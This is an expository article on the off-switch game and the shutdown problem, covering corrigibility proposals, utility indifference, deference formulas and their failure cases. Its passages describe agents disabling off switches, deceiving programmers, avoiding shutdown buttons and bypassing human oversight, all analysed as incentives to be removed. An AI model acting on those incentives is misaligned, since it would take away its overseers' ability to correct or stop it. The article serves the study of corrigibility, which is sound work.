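# The Off-Switch Game: When an Agent Will Defer to Shutdown, and How Partial Observability Changes the Answer

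## The shutdown problem and the game that models it

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of an artificial agent that a human can switch off. The agent can take a single available action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to find out when an agent's own incentives would lead it to wait. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017.

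The game simplifies a broader design puzzle called the shutdown problem. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) splits this puzzle into three requirements: an agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, it should not try to prevent or cause the press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. A machine that never does anything meets the first two requirements, but it is difficult to design an agent that meets all three.

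### Why a fixed goal works against the switch

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the game's four inventors, gave the standard example in his June 2016 *Scientific American* article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* Someone sends a robot to fetch coffee and gives it no other instructions. Nobody has programmed it to value its own survival, but it can't deliver the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

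*Utility* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves a goal. For the coffee robot, a delivered cup has utility 1 and no cup has utility 0. *Expected value* is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 10% chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9. If disabling the switch wastes a little time and so lowers utility by 0.01, it has an expected value of 0.99, so an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value disables the switch.

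That calculation depends very little on the goal being coffee. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, makes the same argument about a robot whose goal is to play good chess, since it can't play when it is off. Omohundro thinks the exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, are irrelevant to most real systems. In this argument, self-preservation is a means to many ends and not an end in itself, a distinction that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) draws explicitly. Leaving out a survival instinct therefore doesn't remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, because that incentive comes from the goal.

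Researchers disagree about how far "almost any goal" stretches. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a formal version, in which most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that facts about most possible value functions are a poor guide to how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals. Staying on may serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences, so the argument needs premises about the whole set of goals and their weights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an agent that scores higher by continuing can act on that incentive only if it has an available action that can affect the interruption and a policy that uses it.

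These objections are reasons to doubt confident predictions about real systems, but they don't refute the calculation in the coffee example. An agent with one fixed goal, unfinished work and a switch within reach benefits from disabling the switch unless doing so has a large downside.

### Making the agent indifferent

An early formal attack on the problem came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, despite the default incentive to resist. They made four demands:

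- The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault.
- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Soares and colleagues were not satisfied with penalizing tampering, because the agent would still have an incentive to find forms of tampering that the penalty didn't cover. They also thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They looked instead for an agent with no incentive to tamper in the first place.

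A simple version of the shutdown problem has an agent, its programmers and a button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on its ordinary task if the button stays unpressed and on shutting down if it is pressed. If the task is worth 10 points and shutting down on request is worth 2, the agent gains 0.08 points for each percentage point by which it lowers the chance of a press. It will give up as much as that in task score to deceive the programmers or block the button. If shutting down is instead worth 15 points, the agent gains by provoking a press, if necessary by doing something harmful enough to alarm people. Only making the two scores equal removes both incentives, and they must stay equal as the agent's prospects change. For example, an agent that is indifferent at first has a new reason to stay on if it wins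 the lottery.

One of the co-authors, Stuart Armstrong, had already suggested a way to keep the two scores balanced. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever enough AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to being destroyed. The 2015 version adds a correction to the shutdown score, equal to what the agent could have expected from the task had nobody pressed the button, minus what it expects to score for shutting down. With the first set of numbers above, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8, and the agent expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed.

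Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down after a press and won't give up any task value to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up any task value to keep the button working. For example, suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and it takes slightly more effort to write software that halts the machines safely on shutdown. If the agent skips that effort, its shutdown score falls, but the correction makes up the loss, so it writes software that ignores the button. The agent therefore has no reason to pass the switch on to anything it makes, which violates the last of the four demands.

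The correction also fails in a stranger way, because it is calculated only from cases in which nobody presses the button. Suppose the task score is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. Now suppose it can build an arm that presses its own button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10. The correction guarantees the same 10 after a press, so the agent builds the arm. It acts as though committing to shut down on tails could prevent tails, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news.

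They concluded that the problem was wide open. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed later work. A successor called causal indifference scores the agent as if someone had set the instruction from outside, regardless of how the agent influenced it. That gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building subagents that ignore it, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. None of the algorithms they reviewed met all four demands.

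The coffee robot loses out when the switch is pressed, and the indifferent agent is compensated for that loss, but neither learns anything from the press about whether it should continue. Thorstad illustrates what is missing with a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk. The dog prefers eating it to dropping it, but once its owner asks, it prefers to drop it. A request to stop can likewise change what an agent expects to happen if it continues, and the off-switch game depends on that possibility.

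### The rules of the off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and an agent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a robot. There is one proposed action, and U is its utility to the human. U is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. If the action doesn't happen, her utility is 0.

The agent moves first and has three options. It can *bypass* the human by taking the action without giving her a chance to stop it, *defer* by proposing the action and waiting, or switch itself off. The human moves only if the agent defers. She then either allows the action, which the agent carries out, or switches the agent off.

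| Agent's choice | If the human would switch it off | If the human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Bypass | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her decision affects the result only in the top row. In the other two the agent has settled the matter before she can move.

Suppose an agent is about to book a non-refundable hotel room for its user. The booking is worth +6 to her if she is still making the trip and −10 if her plans have changed.

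The players have a *common payoff*, meaning both receive the same number from every outcome. If the booking wastes her money, she and the agent both score −10. A human travel agent on commission would not share her payoff, because they would earn the fee whether or not she travels.

Players with a common payoff can still know different things. *Private information* is whatever one player knows and the other doesn't. Here, the user's private information is whether her plans have changed. In the original game, she knows U exactly and has all the private information. She can't tell the agent U in advance because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people can't write down their own utility functions correctly.

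The agent works instead from a *belief*, an assignment of probabilities to the possible values of U. Suppose it puts a probability of 3/4 on the trip going ahead and 1/4 on a change of plan. Bypassing then has an expected value of (3/4 × 6) − (1/4 × 10) = 2, which is higher than the value of switching off, 0.

The value of deferring depends on her *policy*, a rule that determines a player's choice in every situation she might face. For example, she might allow the booking if she is still travelling and switch the agent off if she isn't. Formally, her policy gives the probability that she allows the action for each value of U, so it can account for mistakes.

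A *best response* is the choice with the highest expected payoff given the other player's policy. Against the sensible policy just described, deferring earns 6 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, an average of 4.5. Bypassing earns an average of 2, so the agent's best response is to defer. If she instead ignores her plans and flips a coin, deferring earns an average of 1, half of what bypassing earns, so the best response is to bypass. The *incentive to defer*, written Δ, is the expected payoff of deferring minus that of the better of the other two options. It is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 in the first case and 1 − 2 = −1 in the second.

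Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the coin-flipping user to lightning, which is as likely to strike a good plan as a bad one, so an agent does well to protect itself against it. A press helps only if it is more likely when the action is bad. In most AI planning problems, an agent can replace its uncertainty about the reward with an average and behave exactly as before, because it has no way to learn more about the reward. With an off switch, the agent's uncertainty matters because it can learn about the reward from a human whose decision depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent unsure whether its action is good or bad does strictly better by deferring to a rational human.

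Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about the utility function a year earlier and thought it insufficient. Their example is an agent told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would investigate, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this result by assuming that the agent pursues what the human values, rather than a formula meant to capture those values. The 2015 objection still applies to an agent whose formula is wrong.

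The model is deliberately simple. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of many more complicated cases, such as those with more people, more machines, deception or physical force. They also note that the model is limited because the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about U. An agent that could learn about U in other ways might do best to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

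### Why an agent might stop when told

The game describes an agent that leaves the decision to the human because its own calculation favours doing so. Agents can also stop for other reasons. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, stops because it cannot do otherwise. As Thornley observes, whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want, while for an agent able to interfere with the switch it also depends on the agent's own goals. Carey and Everitt make the same distinction mathematically, separating the agent's decision to obey from the event of shutdown. An agent may decide to obey but fail to shut down because its subagents keep running, or someone may unplug it after it has decided to disobey.

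According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed that training could also plausibly produce stable corrigibility, by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown-avoidance. Current models mostly stop when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven current models on them. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. We can't tell from these rates whether the models comply out of trained habit or because of a calculation about the user's interests.

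The difference matters when judging an agent because each reason for stopping fails under different conditions. An agent that stops only because it has no alternative may no longer stop once it gains new tools. A trained habit of stopping may not carry over to situations unlike the training. An agent that defers because it calculates that deferring is best can start bypassing the human when its information changes or when it comes to trust the human's judgement less, even if its goals stay the same. The off-switch game can predict only this last kind of failure.

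### Five questions about any agent

To work out whether a given agent's incentives favour deferring, one has to settle the following, in this order.

1. What does each side know? In the original game the human knows U and the agent has only a belief about it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation, and found that bypassing even a perfectly rational human is then sometimes optimal.
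2. How reliable is the human? Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.
3. What does asking cost? The table charges nothing for it, since U is the same whether the agent bypasses the human or waits for her permission. A hotel room that sells out while the agent waits for a reply breaks that assumption.
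4. How many rounds are there? The original game has a single decision. In a longer interaction, the human's answer today changes what the agent knows when it next has to choose whether to ask.
5. What does the agent value? The whole analysis above takes the human's payoff to be the agent's own. An agent that scores only delivered cups of coffee gains nothing when a well-informed human stops it for a good reason.

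## Calculating the incentive to defer when only the human has private information

When the human knows U and the agent does not, the incentive to defer depends on the agent's belief about U and on the human's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write her policy as π(U), the probability that she allows an action worth U to her. If the agent defers, it scores U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, an average of π(U)U. The agent doesn't know U, so it averages again over its belief and gets E[π(U)U], where E stands for expected value. Bypassing is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the incentive to defer is

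Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The incentive to defer, Δ, compares deferring with what the agent would do if it couldn't defer. If E[U] is positive, the agent would act, so deferring changes the outcome only when the human presses the switch. Δ is then the expected harm she prevents minus the expected benefit she blocks, or E[−U(1 − π(U))]. If E[U] is negative, the agent would switch itself off, so deferring changes the outcome only when she allows the action. Δ is then the expected value of the actions she allows, E[π(U)U].

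In the hotel example, a user who makes no mistakes prevents a loss of 10 a quarter of the time and blocks nothing useful, so Δ is again 2.5. If Δ were negative, the agent might bypass her, but an agent that expects the action to do harm and doesn't trust her to stop it switches itself off instead.

### Random and rational humans

Suppose the human allows the action with the same probability p regardless of its value. Deferring is then worth p × E[U], which always lies between 0 and E[U], so it can't beat the better of switching off and bypassing her. For example, if E[U] is 2 and she allows 90% of actions, deferring is worth 1.8, compared with 2 for bypassing her. Deferring equals the better option only if E[U] is 0 or she always makes the choice the agent would have made. The agent therefore has no incentive to ask someone who approves every request, though asking does no harm if E[U] isn't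 negative.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found the same result in a more complicated game, where an agent defends against an adversary and can ask a human which move to make. If the human picks at random, asking is never strictly better than acting alone.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring then pays U if U is positive and 0 if it is negative. For every possible U, that is at least as much as bypassing or switching off would pay, so the average can't be lower either. This is the first part of Theorem 1 in the 2017 paper. The second part is that deferring is strictly better if the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Δ is then the smaller of two amounts:

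- the probability of benefit times the average benefit
- the probability of harm times the average harm.

When the agent is very confident, this Δ is small but not negative. For example, an agent that sees a 99% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it is worth −10 expects 9.8 from bypassing the human and 9.9 from deferring to a rational human.

If the agent is instead certain that U is 5, the human can't improve on its choice, and a 1% chance that she presses the switch makes Δ equal to −0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that is certain of U defers only if the human is rational. Their paper swaps the two cases of the formula for this result. Hadfield-Menell corrects the error in his doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

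Theorem 1 also depends on the human knowing everything relevant. Garber and colleagues found that if she does and is rational, an agent with its own observations can still always defer to her.

### Deferring and the value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare Theorem 1 to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent, roughly one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and who maximises expected utility, always prefers to collect free evidence before deciding. The idea behind the proof is that an agent who looks at the evidence can still do what it would have done without it, so looking can't lower its expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note, and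 that Hosiasson made a similar argument in 1931.

A rational human's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the agent needs to know to choose between acting and switching off. Δ therefore equals the most expected utility the agent should be willing to give up to learn U before choosing. This holds only if asking the human does not itself reduce utility.

Deferring differs from collecting evidence because an agent that defers gives up the decision, while someone who runs an experiment sees the result and then decides. With a rational human this makes no difference, because the agent would follow her answer anyway. With a human who makes mistakes, free advice still can't have a negative expected value, but letting her decide can.

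### A worked example and a rule for equal stakes

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Bypassing the human yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A rational human allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in ten, she allows nine-tenths of the good actions and one-tenth of the bad ones, and deferring yields 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. Her mistakes reduce the agent's expected payoff by 1, but deferring still yields 3 more than bypassing her.

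| Human's error rate | Deferring earns | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | +4 |
| 10% | 5 | +3 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 1 | −1 |

The agent breaks even when she errs 40% of the time, which is also the probability that the action is harmful. To see why, let q be the probability of benefit, e the human's error rate and k the size of the stakes. Deferring earns k times q(1 − e) − (1 − q)e, which simplifies to k(q − e). Bypassing earns k(2q − 1), so deferring is better than bypassing if e is less than 1 − q, the probability of harm. Deferring is better than switching off if e is less than q, the probability of benefit. The agent therefore defers only if her error rate is below both, and

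Δ = k × (the smaller of q and 1 − q, minus e).

When the stakes are equal, this rule leaves the decision to the agent or the human, whichever makes fewer mistakes. An agent that bypasses the human is wrong whenever the action is harmful, and one that switches itself off is wrong whenever the action would have helped, so the agent's error rate when it makes its best guess is the smaller of q and 1 − q. An agent that is 95% sure that its action will help defers only to a human who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

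With the same numbers, suppose the human errs 45% of the time. Deferring earns the agent 1.5, while bypassing her earns 2. If the agent could instead hear her answer and then choose, it would act whatever she said, because even after she objects there is a 55% chance that the action is good. It would earn 2, the same as from bypassing her, so her advice has no value to it. Letting her decide lowers its expected payoff by 0.5.

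Stakes are rarely equal in practice, and people may block good actions more or less often than they miss bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general rule: an agent inclined to act should defer if the expected harm the human would prevent is greater than the expected benefit she would block. In the hotel example, the expected harm is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 and the expected benefit is 6 × 3/4 = 4.5. If the user catches every bad booking, the agent should defer as long as she blocks less than 2.5/4.5, or about 56%, of the good ones. If she makes both kinds of mistake equally often, the limit is 2.5/7, or about 36%. This is higher than the 25% limit under the equal-stakes rule because a bad booking does more harm than a good one does good.

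Wängberg and colleagues say that five numbers are enough to settle the agent's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error:

- the probability that the action is good
- the average benefit if it is good
- the average harm if it is bad
- how often the human is right about good actions
- how often she is right about bad ones.

But these five numbers are enough only if how often she errs doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she blocks a fifth of the actions worth 1 and none of those worth 19. She blocks 10% of good actions, and the average value of a good action is 10, so using the five numbers gives an average loss of 1 per good action. The real loss is 0.1. If people are more careful when more is at stake, calculating the incentive requires the full formula for Δ.

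### Bell-curve beliefs and careful humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a human of just this kind, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that she allows an action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β is the human error parameter. With β = 1, she allows an action worth +1 about 73% of the time and an action worth +3 about 95% of the time, and she stops harmful actions of the same sizes equally often. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows her choice approaches a coin flip. In Hadfield-Menell's dissertation β has the opposite meaning, so a large β there describes a rational human.

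They also gave the agent a belief shaped like a bell curve, or normal distribution. Its mean μ is the agent's best estimate of U, and its standard deviation σ measures how uncertain that estimate is. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper splits the incentive to defer into two parts:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π′(U) is the slope of her policy, the rate at which the probability that she allows the action rises with U. A correction is any decision that overrides the agent's best guess, which means pressing the switch if μ is positive and allowing the action if μ is negative.

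The proof uses the standard fact that E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] when U is normally distributed and f is smooth. Setting f = π gives the value of deferring, μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the alternative is bypassing the human, which is worth μ, so the incentive to defer is σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that she presses the switch. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so the incentive is σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], where E[π] is the probability that she allows the action. The proof in both the paper and the dissertation swaps these two cases, but the theorem is correct.

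The term |μ| × Pr(correction) is what the agent would lose if the human's corrections didn't depend on how good the action is. The term σ²E[π′] is what it gains because they do. So the agent won't defer if, on average, the human is less likely to allow better actions. For the policy above, the slope π′ is π(1 − π)/β, which is small if β is large or if the human nearly always gives the same answer.

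Theorem 2 doesn't say directly when Δ is positive, because μ, σ and β affect both parts. The 2017 paper plotted the boundary without giving a formula for it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found an exact one. The agent does at least as well by deferring when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The equal-stakes rule gives a quick way to derive this. Suppose μ is positive and the agent knows that U is either +x or −x, but not which. For a bell-curve belief, the odds that the action is good are e^(2μx/σ²) to 1. The odds that the human decides correctly are e^(x/β) to 1. Because the stakes are equal, the agent should defer if the human's odds of being right are better than its own, which means x/β > 2μx/σ². Cancelling x gives μ < σ²/(2β). This condition is the same for every x, so it also holds for the whole belief. A negative μ gives the mirror image, with switching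 off in place of bypassing.

Agrawal and colleagues proved this differently, by rewriting Δ as an average over a bell curve with its centre shifted down by σ²/(2β) and showing that Δ changes sign when that centre crosses zero.

With σ = β = 1, the threshold is 0.5. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, an agent with μ = 0.48 defers by a small margin. An agent with μ = 0.6 bypasses the human.

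| | μ = 0.48 | μ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing earns | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Deferring earns | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Gain because corrections track U | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Loss if corrections were random | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Δ | +0.007 | −0.031 |

The gain hardly changes between the two columns. The agent with the higher estimate stops deferring because it loses more value from each mistaken press. Neither agent is very sure of its action, with the agent at μ = 0.48 assigning a 32% chance that it is harmful and the agent at μ = 0.6 assigning a 27% chance. They are close to the threshold because this human is also unreliable and is wrong about 31% of the time.

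Because σ is squared, doubling the agent's uncertainty quadruples the estimate at which it stops deferring. Doubling β halves that threshold.

The formula assumes that the human is more careful when more is at stake. If she instead erred equally often whatever the stakes, the agent with μ = 0.48 would defer only if her error rate were below about 23%, although it would defer to the careful human who errs 31% of the time. Her overall error rate alone therefore doesn't predict whether the agent will defer. Wängberg and colleagues criticise both the bell-curve belief and the formula's model of human error as often unnatural. Unless there is evidence that both assumptions fit the case, the threshold is best used to see whether each quantity strengthens or weakens the incentive to defer.

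### The cost of making an agent too uncertain

Since Δ rises with σ, a designer might try to make an agent safer by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a designer who programs an agent without having met its customer. The action's value varies across customers along a bell curve, which the designer knows from market research, and each customer gives the agent a noisy estimate of what the action is worth to her. The designer can make the agent treat that estimate as noisier than it is, which leaves the agent more uncertain about what she wants.

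"The Off-Switch Game" varies the agent's uncertainty and measures both the incentive to defer, Δ, and the average value the agent produces. Value is highest when the agent is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies. Adding uncertainty beyond that point keeps raising Δ but lowers the value. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give numbers for how much value is lost.

Some of the loss can come from deferring to a human who is less reliable than the agent. Suppose an action is worth 10 if good and −10 if bad, it is good with probability 0.95, and the human errs 10% of the time. Bypassing the human then has an expected value of 9, while deferring has an expected value of 8.5. If the designer makes the agent believe the probability is only 0.6, the agent defers, which lowers the expected value by 0.5.

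The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. The human can only accept or reject the action that the agent proposes, and an agent that ignores evidence about what she wants will often propose the wrong one. Suppose each action has a value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the human is rational. An agent that knows nothing about the values proposes an action at random. She rejects it if its value is negative, so the average result is 0.40 however many actions there are. An agent that knows the values proposes the best action.

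| Available actions | Agent that knows nothing | Agent that knows the values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.54 |

With one action available, the agent's ignorance loses no value, because the human can veto the action if it is bad. With ten, it loses almost three-quarters of the possible value. Yet the ignorant agent has a Δ of 0.40, while an agent that knows the values has a Δ of 0 because it never needs correcting. A high Δ is therefore not in itself a sign of a good design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that incentives for oversight are probably harder to create when an agent's decisions are more complex.

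They advise designers to represent the uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Dable-Heath and colleagues add that an agent can't reasonably count as autonomous if it needs human oversight for every action. They leave open how to build one that asks for oversight only in critical cases.

### When deferring is undesirable

The self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool combines a nearly certain agent with a very unreliable human. The car should clearly drive there safely, and if something were wrong with its driving, a toddler could hardly identify the problem or respond sensibly. Suppose the stakes are ±10, the car is 99% sure that it should keep driving, and the toddler presses the switch at random half the time. Then Δ = 10 × (0.01 − 0.5) = −4.9, so the car does not defer. With an adult passenger who errs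 one time in 200, Δ would be +0.05, and the same car would defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning, and that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Three of the same researchers returned to the question with Smitha Milli in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). The paper contrasts an owner who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going too fast in the snow with a child who switches on manual driving by accident. The car should give way to the owner but not to the child. In the paper's model, the robot hears a human's order before deciding whether to obey, so it treats the order as advice and can use it to work out what the human wants.

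They proved that, if the robot's model of the human is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The best robot obeys every order only if the human is rational. If she isn't, a robot that always obeys gives up some value. Their robot also disobeyed more as it learned what she wanted, which matters when the interaction has several rounds.

These results don't mean that a negative Δ makes it right to bypass the human. The agent calculates Δ from its own belief, so an overconfident agent gets the same answer as the car with the toddler. *The Veto Variable* lists calibrated uncertainty (confidence that matches how often the agent is right) as a condition for deference, along with the human's decisions being informative and the agent having no other source of the same information.

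The ±10 example shows how much an overconfident agent can lose. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, and the agent is 95% sure of an action that is in fact good with probability 0.6. The agent bypasses her and gets an expected payoff of 2, when deferring would have given it 5. It loses 3, six times what the underconfident agent lost by making the opposite mistake.

More generally, suppose the stakes are k and the human's error rate is e. Deferring loses at most k × e compared with bypassing, which happens when the action is certain to help. Bypassing loses at most k × (1 − e) compared with deferring, which happens when the action is certain to do harm. The maximum loss from bypassing is therefore larger whenever the human errs less than half the time.

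Milli and colleagues reach a similar view for a different reason. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey. But they are almost certain that a robot's model of human preferences and behaviour will be wrong, so for now they advise designers to err on the side of obedience.

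## Checking the assumptions behind the deference result

If the human is rational and knows what an action is worth, an agent does at least as well by deferring to her as by bypassing her. Garber and colleagues study what happens when she doesn't see everything relevant. Even if she sees everything relevant, several other assumptions can fail, and an agent may then bypass a human it should have asked.

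### The cost of asking

The original game assumes that asking the human takes no time or effort. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that in practice the human spends time and effort evaluating a proposal, and the agent has to wait while she does. The off-switch game is a simple example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a family of games in which the human and the agent share a payoff that only the human knows.

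If asking a question reduces the value of deferring by c, measured in the same units as U, the agent defers only if Δ is greater than c.

Confident agents have a small Δ, so even a small loss from asking can stop them from deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two versions of a hotel booking example. In the first, the assistant thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. The average payoff is 10 from booking without asking and 18 from deferring to a rational user, so the assistant asks as long as asking reduces the payoff by less than 8. In the second, the range is −10 to 90. The average payoff is 40 from booking and 40.5 from deferring, so the assistant doesn't ask if asking reduces the payoff by more than 0.5, even though there is a 10% chance that the user doesn't want the room.

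If an action would either gain or lose k, a penalty of c for asking the human has the same effect as adding c/k to her error rate. Suppose she errs 10% of the time and the penalty is 1. The agent then treats her as if she erred 20% of the time when the stakes are ±10, and 11% of the time when they are ±100. A fixed penalty therefore discourages questions mainly when the stakes are small.

Freedman and Gleave think this is often what people want. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a couch cushion. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would need so much attention as to be practically useless. In a comment on the post, Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when it is really uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated.

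The agent can also lose the opportunity by waiting. In the earlier example of the non-refundable room, deferring to a user who makes no mistakes earns 4.5, and bypassing her earns 2. The agent should still defer unless the chance that the room sells out before she replies is above 5/9, or about 56%.

Checking this assumption means estimating what a question costs in time, effort and lost opportunities, and comparing that with Δ for the actions that could do the most harm. The cost that the agent's own objective assigns to questions is also worth checking, because the agent will ask too rarely if it is too high. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, show that an agent certain of the human's preferences is indifferent between asking a rational human and making the same choice itself when asking is free, but never asks if there is any positive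 cost. They advise people who value the off switch not to treat their own messages to the agent as a cost.

Asking about a whole plan at once, an obvious repair, can remove most of the benefit of asking. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, and each question reduces the payoff by 0.5. Asking a rational human about one step has a Δ of 1, so asking about all ten gains 5 overall. If she can only accept or reject the whole plan, she will almost always accept it, because the good steps nearly always outweigh the bad ones. Δ is then about 0.003, so the agent doesn't ask. Long plans are also harder to judge. Freedman and Gleave suggest having people approve small, simple actions to keep their mistakes rare, but the number of questions then grows in proportion to the task's length.

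An agent that acts without asking first may still shut off when told to. Freedman and Gleave note that theirs does, and that it values feedback. Shutting off on command protects the human only if she notices the action in time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the problem as deciding where to use limited human attention, and doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

### Errors in the agent's model of the human

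The deference theorem allows the agent to be uncertain about U, but it assumes that the agent gives the true U some probability and interprets the human's decision correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how one programming error can make deference fail.

In the first game, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. She tells the agent which action to take, and the agent decides whether to obey. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, which would make the agent value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

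The faulty agent estimates the risky action's value at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever she orders. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever she does.

Carey then adds a shutdown button and tries several repairs.

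| Change to the game | What the faulty agent does when θ is 1 | Can the human expect a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Button added, and the agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, but the agent can avoid the button | Avoids the button | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working agent | No, 0 |
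| Compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Compensation for shutting down, and avoiding the button pays a little | Avoids the button | No |

Adding only the button fails because the faulty agent can't learn from an order to shut down. It assigns zero probability to the action being harmful, so its Δ is zero if it thinks the human is rational and negative if it thinks she sometimes errs. In Gleave's milder example, an AI is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If the person asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are biased against admitting their plain tastes.

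Hard-coding helps because the human can order the safe action first. A working agent obeys, for a payoff of 1, while a faulty agent ignores her and reaches the button, where she shuts it down for a payoff of 0. The agent works with probability 0.9, so the average payoff is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. But a faulty agent will bypass the button if there is a way round it.

The last two rows test a simple version of Armstrong's utility indifference, with the compensation calculated from the point where the agent reaches the button. It works if avoiding the button gives the agent slightly less utility than passing it. Carey thinks it is just as realistic that the agent could have another use for the button's physical or computing resources, which would give it a small reason to avoid the button.

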